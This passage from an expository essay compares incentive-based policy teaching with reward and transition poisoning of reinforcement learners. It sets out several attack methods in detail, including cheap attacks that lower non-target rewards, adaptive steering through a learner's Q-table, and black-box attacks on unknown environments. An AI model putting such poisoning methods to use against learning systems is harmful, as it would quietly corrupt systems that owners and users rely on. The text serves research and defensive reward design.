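2. The attacker gives the learner feedback from this environment, so the learner's regret guarantee now applies there.
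3. In this environment, every departure from the target policy costs the learner at least a fixed amount, η.
4. A learner with low regret can't have lost η very often, so it must have followed the target policy most of the time.

One finds η by converting the average-reward margin ε into a Q-value margin, as in attacks on planners. If μ is the largest share of time that any neighbouring policy spends in the state where it differs from the target, then any departure from the target's action lowers the Q-value by at least η = ε / μ.

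This loss doesn't have to show up in the next reward, because a bad action may pay well now and lead to a bad state. The proof therefore also keeps track of V(s), which in this setting measures how much more than the long-run average the agent can expect to collect if it starts in s. When the learner follows the target, its reward plus the change in V averages ρ* per step. When it departs from the target, the sum is lower by at least η. Over a whole run, the changes in V cancel except for the difference between the first state and the last, so

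expected mismatches ≤ (expected regret + 2 · max |V|) / η

Suppose ε is 0.1, μ is 0.5 and V never exceeds 5 in size. Then η is 0.2, and a learner with a regret of 100 after 10,000 steps departs from the target at most 550 times, or in 5.5% of steps. If its regret is 1,000 after a million steps, it departs at most 5,050 times, or in about 0.5% of steps.

The regret in this formula counts only the rewards the learner sees. In the two-state example, a learner that the attacker has led to move at nearly every step can have very low regret in the poisoned environment while earning almost nothing in the real one. A better learning algorithm makes the attack easier, because a learner that quickly stops taking inferior actions also quickly stops departing from the target.

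For learners that discount future rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues count suboptimal steps instead of regret in the longer version of their paper. A step is suboptimal if no near-optimal policy would take the learner's action. When the target policy beats every other policy by a sufficient margin, it is the only near-optimal policy, so every mismatch is a suboptimal step. Researchers have proved limits on how many such steps some algorithms can take, including classic Q-learning, which updates a table of Q-values after each action.

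### Why changes to target actions keep costing the attacker

The cost of attacking an online learner adds up over time. An attacker who alters the reward for the target action adds to this cost every time the learner takes that action. If the attacker alters only the rewards for non-target actions, the cost grows only when the learner departs from the target, which happens less and less often.

In the two-state example, the attacker wants the agent to always move. In each of the three solutions below, moving earns 1 more than staying and both states are equally good, so the learner's regret equals the number of times it has stayed. If its regret is 50 after 10,000 steps, it has stayed 50 times and moved 9,950 times.

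| Solution | Change per stay | Change per move | Cost of 50 stays | Cost of 9,950 moves | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment only | 0 | +2 | 0 | 19,900 | 19,900 |
| Split attack | −1 | +1 | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |
| Lower non-target rewards only | −2 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The split attack had the smallest ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms against a planner, but here it changes rewards by 100 times as much in total as the non-target attack, which lowers only the reward for staying. The gap widens with time. If regret grows in proportion to √T, the learner will have stayed 500 times after a million steps. By then, the split attack will have changed rewards by a total of 1,000,000 and the non-target attack by 1,000.

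Adding up changes over time brings the attacker's measure closer to the principal's, because both now count a change only when the agent encounters it. A principal who used the payment-only solution would also spend 19,900 (without discounting). But the principal can't use punishments, which rules out the cheapest solution, so it has to pay for every step on which the agent complies. The attacker can instead reduce the reward for staying, which works like a fine that the learner rarely incurs, and so change rewards only on the steps when the agent doesn't comply. It still has to keep the reduction in place, because the learner occasionally tries staying again and would eventually go back to its old policy if it started to receive the genuine reward of 1.

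To get such an attack in general, Rakhsha and colleagues take the programme they use against planners and also require that target actions keep their original rewards. The target policy then keeps its original value, so the minimum reduction for each non-target action doesn't depend on the reductions for the others. The same solution is therefore best under every norm. With p = 1, the expected average cost is at most the largest reduction times the expected share of mismatches, and it approaches zero over time.

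In the two-state example, a tiny margin is enough against a planner, and a larger one requires a larger change to the rewards. Against a learner, a larger margin can reduce the total change. A learner with a regret of 50 can stay 500 times if each stay adds only 0.1 to its regret. The attacker then has to lower the reward by 1.1 each time, for a total change of 550. With a margin of 10, the learner can stay only five times, and the total is 5 × 11 = 55. This calculation keeps regret fixed, but guarantees for learning algorithms usually assume rewards within a known range. A penalty of 11 in an environment where rewards lie between 0 and 1 might break that assumption or reveal the attack.

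The same method works for attacks on transitions if redirecting non-target actions is enough to make the target policy best. Very drastic changes can backfire, because some algorithms have higher regret when certain states are hard to reach. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore advise considering the length of the run when choosing the minimum transition probabilities.

Online reward poisoning predates these attacks on Markov decision processes. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the bandit attacks of 2018, at least one of which already worked by lowering the rewards of non-target actions.

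### A test against UCRL

Rakhsha and colleagues tested their 2020 attacks on UCRL, an algorithm that keeps a range of plausible values for the rewards and transitions and acts as if the most favourable ones were true. This optimism leads it to try actions it has little data on. They used their four-state chain, with a reward of −2.5 in the first state and a margin of 0.1, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They compared attacks that could change anything with attacks that could change only non-target actions, and also ran the learner without an attack.

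The attacks on non-target actions got the learner to follow the target policy, and their average cost fell towards zero. When the attacker could also change target actions, the total cost grew in proportion to time. The same pattern held for attacks on rewards and on transitions, and in a navigation task with nine states. The results match the theory well, but they cover one algorithm in two small environments. Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show which kinds of learning algorithm are most vulnerable.

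### Different gaps in knowledge

The main unknown in policy teaching is the agent's rewards. Zhang and Parkes chose not to ask the agent about them directly, because such questions are intrusive and a principal who can't impose actions on the agent probably can't make it answer questions either.

The principal learns by offering incentives and observing how the agent responds. Many reward functions are consistent with the agent's current policy, and the principal picks one as a guess. It then works out incentives that would lead an agent with those rewards to a policy the principal values more than any it has seen so far, and offers them to the real agent. If the agent doesn't respond as predicted, the guess was wrong, and the agent's new policy also rules out other reward functions close to the guess. If the agent does respond as predicted, the guess may still be wrong, but the principal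 has found a better policy. From then on, it considers only reward functions that would allow a further improvement. The process ends when none are left. This always happens after finitely many rounds, because every round either rules out a region of reward functions of some minimum size or improves the result by a minimum amount.

In the two-state example, suppose the principal knows that moving earns the agent nothing, but doesn't know what staying earns. If the agent still stays when the principal offers 2 per move, staying must earn at least 2. If the agent moves when the offer rises to 4, staying can earn at most 4. In Zhang and Parkes's simulations of a child walking home, the best method of choosing guesses took fewer than seven rounds on average for every problem size they tested. But with a real child, each round would last until the child had settled into a new routine.

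By contrast, the attacker in Rakhsha and colleagues' 2020 work knows the rewards and transitions but not the learning algorithm, and assumes that the learner's regret is low. An attacker who doesn't know the environment in advance still has an advantage over the principal, because it can observe the learner's rewards directly, while the principal has to infer the agent's rewards from its choices. But the attacker sees a reward only for the action the learner takes, and a good learner soon stops taking most actions.

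### Attackers who can see what the learner has learned

Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker that knows even more than the one in Rakhsha and colleagues' 2020 work. This attacker knows the environment, knows that the learner uses Q-learning, and can see the learner's table of Q-values at every step. It can change each reward by at most a fixed amount. It tries to minimise the number of steps at which the Q-values disagree with the target policy, regardless of the total size of the changes.

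A fixed attack, which always makes the same change for the same state and action, can be slow because the learner has to reach distant states by chance. An adaptive attack uses the learner's Q-values to steer it toward the target states. The attacker first leads the learner to the target state farthest from the start and gets it to prefer the desired action there, then moves on to the next farthest without undoing what the learner has already learned. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in grid worlds, the number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states if the attacker has only a few target states and can make large enough changes.

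They tested adaptive and fixed attacks on chains of states. In a five-state chain, the agent gets −0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal at one end, while the attacker wants it to keep walking into the wall at the other end. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's Q-values disagreed with the target for an average of 30.4 steps under the adaptive attack and 9,430 under a fixed attack. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the adaptive attacker could change each reward by up to 1 and the fixed attacker by only 0.2. When the limit was 0.1 for both, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones. But when the limit was 2 for both, the best fixed attack they found took time that grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain, while the time for adaptive attacks grew only linearly.

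Zhang and colleagues also give limits on the size of the changes an attacker needs. With the Q-values from the two-state example, no attack can enforce "always move" in the long run if each change is smaller than

½ · (1 − 0.9) · (10 − 9) = 0.05,

even if the attacker sees the whole Q-table. A fixed attack is certain to work if the limit is above

½ · (1 + 0.9) · (10 − 9) = 0.95.

These are the same factors as in Ma and colleagues' bounds, and they again leave a wide gap. In this example, a fixed attack works whenever the limit exceeds 0.5, because the attacker can then lower the reward for staying and raise the reward for moving by just over half a point each.

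### Attackers who have to learn the environment

Rakhsha and colleagues' 2021 attack requires no advance knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. Their attacker faces a series of learners that take turns in the same environment, such as virtual assistants that each learn to serve similar users. The attacker uses the first few learners to collect data and attacks the rest.

To collect data, the attacker replaces every reward with a coin flip, 0 or 1, whatever the learner does. No action is then better than any other, but the learner can't rule out small differences. If it rarely tried some action, it would do badly in a nearly identical environment where that action was slightly better. An algorithm that works well in every environment therefore has to keep trying all the actions. Meanwhile, the attacker records the genuine rewards and the transitions.

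The attacker has a range of environments that fit the data. It lowers the rewards of non-target actions enough to make the target policy best in all of them, and leaves the rewards of target actions unchanged. More data narrows the range and allows smaller reductions, but collecting it adds to the attack cost. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that with enough learners, the average attack cost comes close to that of an attacker who knew the environment from the start.

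In the two-state example, a coin flip changes each reward by 0.5 on average, for a total of 5,000 over 10,000 steps. The non-target attack changes rewards by a total of 100 per learner. If the data from one learner were enough to attack another 1,000, the average total would be about 105 per learner, or slightly more if the attacker had to allow for remaining uncertainty. With only one learner to attack, the attacker could not spread the 5,000 from exploration over other learners. An attacker who has watched other learners behave naturally can skip the coin flips.

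Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, attack an unknown environment by changing its transitions. Their attacker adjusts physical settings such as gravity or friction without knowing exactly how they affect the environment. A neural network condenses the learner's observed states and actions into a summary of how the learner and the environment behave, and a second component uses this summary to choose the next adjustment. In a grid navigation task, the attack did about as well as the group's 2021 attack, which needed full knowledge of the environment. Xu and colleagues also tested the new attack on a control task with continuous states.

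This method has no proof comparable to Rakhsha and colleagues'. The attacker must train by repeatedly resetting the learner and its environment, so both attacks need access to many learning runs to make up for missing knowledge. The table compares what the principals and attackers know at the start.

| | Transitions | Agent's rewards | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Parkes, 2008 | Known | Unknown; inferred from choices | Known to be optimal planning |
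| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2020 | Known | Known | Unknown, apart from low regret |
| Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Known | Known | Known, including current Q-values |
| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2021 | Unknown; estimated from feedback | Unknown; estimated from feedback | Unknown, apart from efficient learning |
| Xu and colleagues, 2022 | Unknown; inferred from behaviour | Unknown | Unknown |

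### Bounded budgets and neural networks

More knowledge doesn't help an attacker who can't make large enough changes. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* cites a 2022 paper by Rangi and colleagues on episodic learning, where the agent starts afresh after a limited number of steps. The 2022 paper shows that poisoning with a bounded budget can be infeasible even with finitely many states and actions.

The two-state example shows how a restriction on the rewards can prevent the attacks that require the least manipulation. Suppose all rewards, including false ones, must lie between 0 and 1. An attacker who leaves the reward for moving at 0 can lower the reward for staying only to 0, which produces a tie. To make moving strictly better, the attacker has to raise its reward every time the learner moves. The attack can still work, but the total change to the rewards grows in proportion to time. *When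 Can You Poison Rewards?* gives an exact test for when an attacker can avoid this growth in environments with a linear structure.

Much of the later work concerns deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks replace tables of Q-values or actions. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) uses "policy teaching" as another name for targeted poisoning. It points out that an attacker is unlikely to know the parameters of a large environment, and presents an attack on deep learners that doesn't need them. According to Rakhsha and colleagues' 2021 paper, the attack worked well against several standard algorithms, including PPO, but the evidence was only experimental.

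Proofs are harder here because deep learning algorithms generally lack the regret guarantees that the 2020 argument depends on. In *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2025) instead assume that an efficient learner mostly takes optimal or near-optimal actions. From this they prove a minimum level of efficiency for their attack, though the proof doesn't cover a learner that keeps taking poor actions. In experiments with popular environments and current algorithms, the attack led learners to various target policies on limited budgets.

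## Whether teaching and attacking are the same problem

Several researchers who study poisoning say that attacking a learner and teaching it are the same problem. "Teaching and attacking are mathematically equivalent," Ma and colleagues write in their 2019 paper, where they compare their attack with teaching by demonstration. Rakhsha and colleagues make the same claim about poisoning and machine teaching. The most general version comes from Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*. Their teacher chooses training data D to minimise

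TeachingRisk(model) + η · TeachingCost(D)

where the model is whatever the learner learns from D. The risk measures how far the model is from what the teacher wants, and η sets the weight of the cost. A geologist who picks rock samples for students fits this formula. So does a spammer who sends specially designed emails to a filter that keeps adjusting itself, until the filter lets certain spam through. To get data poisoning, one lets D be the original data plus some changes and measures the cost by the norm of the changes.

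None of these statements is about paying an agent. But Rakhsha and colleagues also list Zhang and Parkes's work among poisoning attacks, so their claim would have to cover a principal who pays. For that case, the argument runs as follows:

- Both parties have a target that the learner would not choose by itself.
- Both change what the learner bases its choice on, and leave the choice to the learner.
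- Both look for the cheapest change that satisfies the inducement constraint.
- The two therefore differ only in intention.

Zhu and colleagues sort applications of machine teaching by "intention", from angelic to adversarial. Later work on games makes the same distinction. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) studies a designer who changes a game's payoffs so that the players choose particular actions. A benevolent designer might want everyone to volunteer for a common cause when each player would rather leave it to the others, while a malicious one might want actions that benefit only itself. They write, "For both contexts the mathematical question is the same."

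### Targets and costs

Principals and attackers can each have a single target policy or accept any of several. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) consider a designer who only lists the actions that the agent must avoid. With 20 states and two permitted actions in each, about a million policies are acceptable. They prove that even approximating the smallest suitable reward change is NP-hard, while Rakhsha and colleagues' attack, which has a single target, is tractable. This difference doesn't separate teachers from attackers, because the difficulty comes from the number of acceptable policies, and an attacker who would accept any of a million bad policies has the same problem.

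A principal tries to limit payments, while an attacker tries to limit edits. Banihashem and colleagues suggest that the distance between the old and new rewards can represent either the incentives a principal provides or the stealth of an attack. But it is a poor measure of incentives because it counts a fine as an expense to the principal.

### A payment and a false report

A principal and an attacker both change the rewards the agent plans with, but a principal also changes the rewards the agent receives. In the two-state example, if a principal offers 2 per move, the agent plans on 2 and receives 2. If moving earns 0 and an attacker changes the recorded reward to 1, the agent plans on 1 but still receives 0.

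| | Planned reward for staying | Planned reward for moving | Value the agent expects | Value by the real rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes, and the agent stays | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A principal pays 2 per move | 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| An attacker swaps the recorded rewards | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| An attacker records 2 for moving and pays nothing | 1 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

The principal who pays 2 per move and the attacker who only records 2 give the agent the same rewards to plan with. Moving is best by the same margin, and the change in rewards has the same norm. But the principal's agent gets 20 and the attacker's gets nothing, because only the principal pays. The same would hold whatever the intention. A well-meaning principal who promised 2 per move and never paid would also leave the agent with nothing, and a malicious one who paid would leave it with 20.

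When the attacker swaps the recorded rewards, the agent expects 10, as it did before the attack, so it can't detect the attack from its expected return. According to *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the policy of an agent without a defence may do arbitrarily badly under the original rewards. If moving really earned −100 in this example, the agent would end up with −1,000, though the attacker would need larger edits to get it to move.

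A ban on punishments would not protect the victim, because the ban only works if the agent receives the incentives. The attacker who records a reward of 2 for moving lowers no rewards and so obeys the ban, but the victim still loses everything.

The distinction between a payment and a false report is less clear when an attacker changes transitions instead of rewards. An attacker who manipulates a market changes where the agent's actions really lead, so the agent isn't working from a false record. The harm may come later, if the attacker leaves and the agent keeps following a policy that suited the manipulated market. A parent who removes the training wheels from a bicycle also changes the conditions under which the child learned, but waits until the child can ride without them.

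### Who is harmed

Unlike a payment, which a person can spend, a program's reward is only a number. An online learner under attack actually receives the altered number at every step. The number is false because it no longer measures what the program's owner wanted it to measure.

In their 2021 work on defences, Banihashem and colleagues judge the victim's performance by the original rewards, which the victim doesn't know. This makes sense if those rewards stand for somebody's interests. When an attacker gets an inventory program to order the wrong goods, the company that runs the program loses money. Zhu and colleagues call the spam filter in their example the victim, but the attack harms the people who have to read the spam.

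So the 20 and the 0 in the table usually affect different parties. In policy teaching, the agent, such as a customer or a student, receives the 20. In an attack on software, the 0 is normally a loss for whoever deployed it.

Policy teaching can harm an employer in the same way, because Zhang and Parkes's conditions protect the agent but not the people the agent works for. Suppose the agent is a purchasing manager whose bonus matches the employer's profits, and a supplier secretly pays the manager 2 per order to switch to its goods. The manager knows the terms, receives the money and isn't punished, so the incentives are admissible if the supplier can afford them. The manager ends up with 20, while the employer's profits fall from 10 to 0. The employer would have lost just as much if the supplier had tampered with the company's data.

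### What the agent would do if it knew

In their framework for environment design, Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent perceives everything relevant to its decisions. They add in a footnote that one could instead define the agent's behaviour by what it perceives. Under that definition, tampering with the agent's perception could also count as environment design.

Like an attacker's victim, a student often doesn't know that someone is influencing what it learns. Zhu and colleagues say that the student doesn't anticipate being taught in the vast majority of the settings that researchers study.

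A better test is whether the agent would choose the same policy if it knew everything. An agent that cares only about reward and gets 2 for every move would keep moving even if it learned who was providing the reward and why. But a victim that learned the real rewards would go back to staying.

This test doesn't require a teacher to use only true data. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that estimates the slope of a line through the origin, using a method that pulls its estimates towards zero. If the true slope is 1 and the learner sees the correct point (1, 1), it estimates a slope of 0.5 under a typical setting of the method. If the teacher shows it the false point (1, 2) instead, it estimates 1. A fully informed learner would choose the same slope, so the false point does no harm. An attacker can mislead a learner with true data by showing it only an unrepresentative selection.

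Zhu and colleagues describe teaching and attacking with one formula, but they treat the teacher's intention, the teacher's honesty and the student's awareness as separate matters. Their overview therefore doesn't support the conclusion that teaching and attacking differ only in intention.

### What the shared theorems cover

One can accept all of these differences and still hold that teaching and attacking are equivalent. Who pays, who knows and who loses depend on what the rewards stand for or on conditions added to the problem. A theorem about the inducement constraint holds whatever the rewards stand for.

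In Ma, Wu and Zhu's work on games, the designer changes the payoffs so that each player does best by taking the target action, whatever the others do, but leaves them unchanged for the case where everyone takes it. Suppose the target is for two players to both volunteer. If only one does, that player gets more than if both had volunteered, and the other gets less by the same amount. If the players' learning algorithms have low regret, both volunteer in nearly every round, so the designer rarely has to alter a payoff and its average cost per round approaches zero. Rakhsha and colleagues' attack on online learners works for the same reason.

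Ma, Wu and Zhu also describe two ways to change the payoffs. In a game about money, the designer can use taxes or subsidies. In rock-paper-scissors, the designer "makes up" a result and tells the players who won. The same theorem covers both, although only taxes and subsidies transfer money.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Game Changer Problem*, prove another result that applies to both kinds of designer. They require all payoffs to come from a fixed list, such as the grades from A to F. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the designer can make a chosen pair of actions the only equilibrium if and only if the list has at least three values. Three are necessary because player 1 must win less by deviating alone and player 2 must lose more. If each payoff is the amount player 1 wins from player 2, the designer needs one value below the target's and one above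 it. They say that an attacker could use such methods to control the players and that a benevolent policymaker could use them to encourage volunteering.

Intention can still affect which changes a designer prefers. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, consider both a designer who wants a fair game and an adversary who wants to favour one player. Both want to keep the changes small. But only the adversary has to worry that players might become suspicious if the new game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, because most games have equilibria in which players do.

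Teaching and attacking therefore have equivalent constraints but differ as complete problems. With different limits and costs, a principal and an attacker may choose different rewards, or only one of them may be able to reach the target. Zhu and colleagues' formula can accommodate these differences because it leaves the cost open, allowing spending limits and bans on punishment as well as norms. But a formula that general covers almost any attempt to influence a learner, so two problems can share it without having much else in common.

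### Hard cases

If intention isn't enough to separate teaching from attacking, we can consider at least four other criteria: whether the change in reward is real, whether the agent knows about it, whether whoever makes it has the authority to do so, and how it affects people's welfare. The table applies these criteria to five cases.

| Case | Is the change real? | Does the agent know? | Does the party have authority? | Who gains or loses? |
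|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop offers a discount | Yes | Yes | Yes, over its own prices | The customer gains |
| A company secretly funds a subsidy | Yes | It knows the payment but not the source | Yes, over its own money | The recipient gains; others may lose |
| A regulator makes a route slower | Yes | Usually | Yes, within the law | Users of the route lose; others may gain |
| An intruder tampers with a robot's sensor | No | No | No | The owner loses |
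| A developer edits the reward of its own system | Only if the task itself has changed | Usually not | Yes, over the system | It depends on the edit |

All four criteria count the discount as teaching and the intruder's tampering as an attack. But the criteria can disagree if these cases change slightly. If the shop invents a higher "original" price, the customer still pays the advertised price, but the shop has misstated the size of the discount. If a company hires someone to tamper with its own sensors as a security test, the readings are false but the tester has permission.

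As an example of a hidden subsidy, suppose a seed company secretly funds a foundation that pays farmers to plant the company's new seed. The payments are real, and a farmer who cares only about the money would accept them even knowing their source. Another farmer may take the subsidy as independent evidence that the seed is good, and so form a false belief about the harvest. That farmer might refuse the payment if the company disclosed its role.

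The effect on the agent can't be the only criterion, because a regulator can lower the agent's value as much as an attacker can. Zhang and colleagues' examples of environment design include a network operator who changes the delay on a link, and obstacles that alter a robot's plans. In the two-state example, a regulator could lower the real reward for staying from 1 to −1. The agent would then always move, and its value would fall from 10 to 0, as it does under attack. But moving would now be the right choice, since always staying would be worth −10. Under attack, the real reward for staying is still 1, so a victim that ignored the false records and stayed would get 10. A regulator may also have good reasons to accept the agent's loss, such as less traffic for people living along the route.

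The developer's case is difficult because Zhang and Parkes explicitly exclude it from policy teaching. They contrast policy teaching, where a principal can only add incentives, with apprenticeship learning, where a developer can freely choose a machine's reward function.

Banihashem and colleagues (2022) study a designer who gives an agent rewards that differ from the original ones, for example to keep it away from unsafe actions. The agent plans with the altered rewards, just as the victim of an attack would. If the designer cares only about keeping the changes small, the problem generalises Rakhsha and colleagues' attack. But the designer can also give weight to how well the agent performs under the original rewards, which the attacker's objective leaves out.

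By the first two criteria, this looks like an attack, because the rewards are false and the agent doesn't know. By authority and welfare it doesn't, and those criteria seem more important here. A program with no interests of its own loses nothing when its developer changes its rewards, but the people who rely on it may. Suppose a developer secretly rewards a shopping assistant for recommending expensive products. The developer has authority over the assistant but not over its users' money, so the users are in much the same position as the owner of a poisoned system.

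## What the shared mathematics means for developers who write rewards

An agent plans the same way whether an attacker falsified its rewards or a developer got them wrong. Some proven limits on the harm from attacks therefore also apply to mistakes, as long as the proofs don't assume the change was deliberate.

### How large a mistake the rewards can absorb

Ma and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much an attack must change the rewards, and a developer can use it as a tolerance for mistakes. If every reward is wrong by less than the bound, the mistake can't make a particular wrong policy best by the chosen margin. In the two-state example, with "always move" as the wrong policy and a margin of 1, the bound on the largest single error is ½ · (1 − 0.9) · 2 = 0.1, where 2 is the policy's shortfall in Q-value including the margin. The true minimum is 1, the size of the split attack, so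 the bound is only a tenth of the error that the developer could tolerate.

Comparing whole policies gives a closer estimate. If every reward is wrong by at most δ, the discounted total of any policy changes by at most δ / (1 − γ), which is 10δ here. The errors can lower the value of always staying by 10δ and raise the value of always moving by 10δ, so they can close a gap of at most 20δ. Always moving is worth 10 less than always staying, so the two can't tie until δ reaches 0.5. At that point, all four rewards could be 0.5, and the agent would be indifferent.

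Much smaller errors can lead to milder mistakes. Suppose the developer sets the rewards for staying in A and for leaving B slightly more than 0.05 too high, and the reward for staying in B too low by the same amount. Under these rewards, the best policy for an agent that starts in B is to move to A and stay there. Ma and colleagues' bound without a margin is 0.05 for this policy, which is exactly the threshold the errors must exceed. But the agent loses only 1 of the 10 it could have earned. In general, if no reward is off by more than δ, a planner loses at most 2δ / (1 − γ) in real rewards.

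Developers don't know how far their rewards are from the right ones, but they can calculate how much error is tolerable. They plan with the written rewards and find the state where the gap in Q-value between the best and second-best actions is smallest. The tolerance is half of that gap times 1 − γ. If every written reward differs from the right one by less than this, the agent's policy is also optimal under the right rewards.

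This tolerance is often tiny. In the two-state example with γ = 0.99, staying still leads by 1, but the tolerance is only 0.005. The tolerance also helps only with small inaccuracies. If a delivery robot's rewards leave out damage to flower beds, the error is as large as the damage.

The 2021 defence that infers the original rewards from the poisoned ones doesn't help developers correct their own mistakes. It assumes that an attacker changed the rewards only as much as the attack required, but a developer's mistake can have any size and direction.

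### Large changes that leave the best policy alone

Some changes to the rewards never affect the best policy, however large they are. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described them in 1999 as potential-based shaping. The developer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and adds

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a long run, nearly everything cancels. The agent receives γΦ(s′) for entering a state, and the next step takes the same amount away again once discounting is included. Only −Φ(s) for the starting state s remains. Every policy's value in s therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

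Ma and colleagues shaped their rewards by using each state's optimal value, 10, as its potential. Staying then earns 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and moving earns 0 + 9 − 10 = −1. When the potential is the optimal value, the best action in any MDP has an expected reward of 0, and every worse action has a negative expected reward. The agent needs to look only one step ahead, which is why the learner in their test finished after one round of computation.

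A developer who knew the optimal values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess about which states are good. Suppose a developer wrongly thinks that B is better than A and gives B a potential of 5 and A a potential of 0. The table compares this potential with a plain bonus of 4.5 for moving from A to B.

| Action | Original reward | With the potential | With the plain bonus |
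|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −5 | 0 |

With the potential, an agent in A still gets 10 for staying and 9 for moving to B and staying there. With the plain bonus, it gets 10 for staying in A, 13.5 for moving to B and staying there, and about 23.7 for always moving between the two. The bonus was meant to get the agent to B, but it makes always moving the optimal policy, even though that is the worst policy under the original rewards.

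The harmless change is larger than the harmful one under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The distance between two reward functions is therefore a poor guide to how differently agents will behave under them. A developer who wants to add hints can avoid this kind of accident by writing them as a potential function.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other bonus based on a step's states and actions can change the best policy in some MDP. In a particular MDP, many other changes also leave the best policy the same, such as lowering both rewards for staying from 1 to 0.8 in the two-state example, but the developer has to know the transitions to be sure. Shaping also preserves any mistakes in the original rewards.

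### Listing what the agent must avoid

An attacker starts with a target policy, but developers usually start with what they value or want to rule out, because a developer who could name the right action in every state would have little reason to train an agent. Without a target policy, it is much harder to find the smallest suitable change to the rewards. Zhang and Parkes used the knapsack problem to show this for principals who know what they value, and Banihashem and colleagues showed it in 2022 for designers who know what the agent must avoid.

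They describe their problem as a dual of reward poisoning. The designer lists the permitted actions for each state, and a policy is "admissible" if it takes only permitted actions in the states it visits. (Zhang and Parkes used the word for incentives, not policies.) The designer then looks for new rewards that minimise

size of the change − λ · (the agent's score under the original rewards)

The size of the reward change is its ℓ2 norm, the score is the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ, and λ sets the weight on the score. Every policy whose score under the new rewards is within ε of the best must be admissible. The designer assumes that the agent will pick whichever of these policies does worst under the original rewards.

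The problem is NP-hard even with λ = 0. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of roughly √(|S| · |A|) of the smallest change. With 100 states and four actions, this factor is 20. The problem is hard because choices in different states affect each other. An action that takes only a small change to teach may lead to a state where every permitted action takes a large one.

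If actions have no effect on the next state, the designer can treat each state separately, and the problem becomes easy. The policy that needs the smallest reward change takes the permitted action with the highest original reward in each state, and this policy also gets the best score. Suppose a state has two forbidden actions with rewards of 5 and 4 and one permitted action with a reward of 2, and the permitted action's reward must be at least 0.5 higher than the others. The smallest change lowers both forbidden rewards to 3.5 and raises the permitted one to 4. Its ℓ2 norm is about 2.5, compared with 3.5 for raising only the permitted reward and 4.3 for lowering only the forbidden ones.

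For other MDPs, Banihashem and colleagues give bounds on the designer's total loss, which is the size of the change plus λ times the score that the agent gives up. If "gap" is the difference in score between the best policy and the best admissible policy, then

(λ + ½ · (1 − γ)) · gap ≤ loss ≤ (λ + 1/μ) · gap + (ε/μ) · √(|S| · |A|)

Here μ is the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in a state it visits. The loss depends only loosely on how much the forbidden behaviour was worth. With λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and μ = 0.01, the factor multiplying the gap is 1.05 on the left and 101 on the right. A second pair of bounds uses Q-values, as Ma and colleagues did for attacks.

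Banihashem and colleagues also propose a local search. It starts with the best admissible policy and calculates how large a change is needed to teach it. It then forbids one of that policy's actions, finds the best remaining policy, and keeps the restriction if the objective improves. The result is always at least as good as the starting point, but it may not be the best possible.

They tested the search in three small navigation tasks:

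- **Cliff.** The agent must not step onto the cells along a cliff edge.
- **Hacked action.** Someone might tamper with the action that leads to the most valuable of three goals, so the designer forbids it.
- **Grass.** The agent earns a reward for walking on grass, which the designer wants to protect.

The table shows the designer's objective (lower is better) for three ways to choose an admissible policy. The greedy method picks a policy with small Q-value shortfalls.

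| Policy to teach | Cliff | Hacked action | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best admissible policy | 1.59 | 14.96 | 9.46 |
| Greedy choice | 3.93 | 5.00 | 17.26 |
| Local search | 1.59 | 3.82 | 7.92 |

In the cliff task, the search kept the best admissible policy, which takes a longer route away from the edge. The greedy policy alternated between the start and the cell below it and never reached the goal. In the other two tasks, the search chose policies that earn less under the original rewards because teaching them required smaller changes to the rewards. In the hacked-action task, for example, the agent went to a goal worth 5 when it could have gone to one worth 10.

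That trade makes sense if large changes are expensive, as they may be for a principal who pays a person. A developer who edits a program can change a reward by 10 as easily as by 0.1. If the size of the change doesn't matter, the problem is easy again, because the developer can attach a very large penalty to every forbidden action. As long as every state has a permitted action, a planner will then choose the best policy that avoids the forbidden ones.

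The hardness result concerns developers who have a reason to stay close to the original rewards, for example because the agent is a person who would have to pay the fines, or an online learner that would incur them while exploring. Neither the fines nor the local search helps with a harmful action that the developer forgot to list. The search also requires a table of states and actions, so it doesn't apply directly to agents that use neural networks.

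### Rewards that are quick to learn from and easy to read

A reward function can make the right policy optimal and still be hard to learn from. Suppose an agent must walk down a corridor of 50 cells and is rewarded only at the end. A learner that explores at random may take a very long time to reach the reward even once. Shaping with the optimal values solves this by making each step informative, but nearly every cell then needs its own number, and a person would struggle to check them all.

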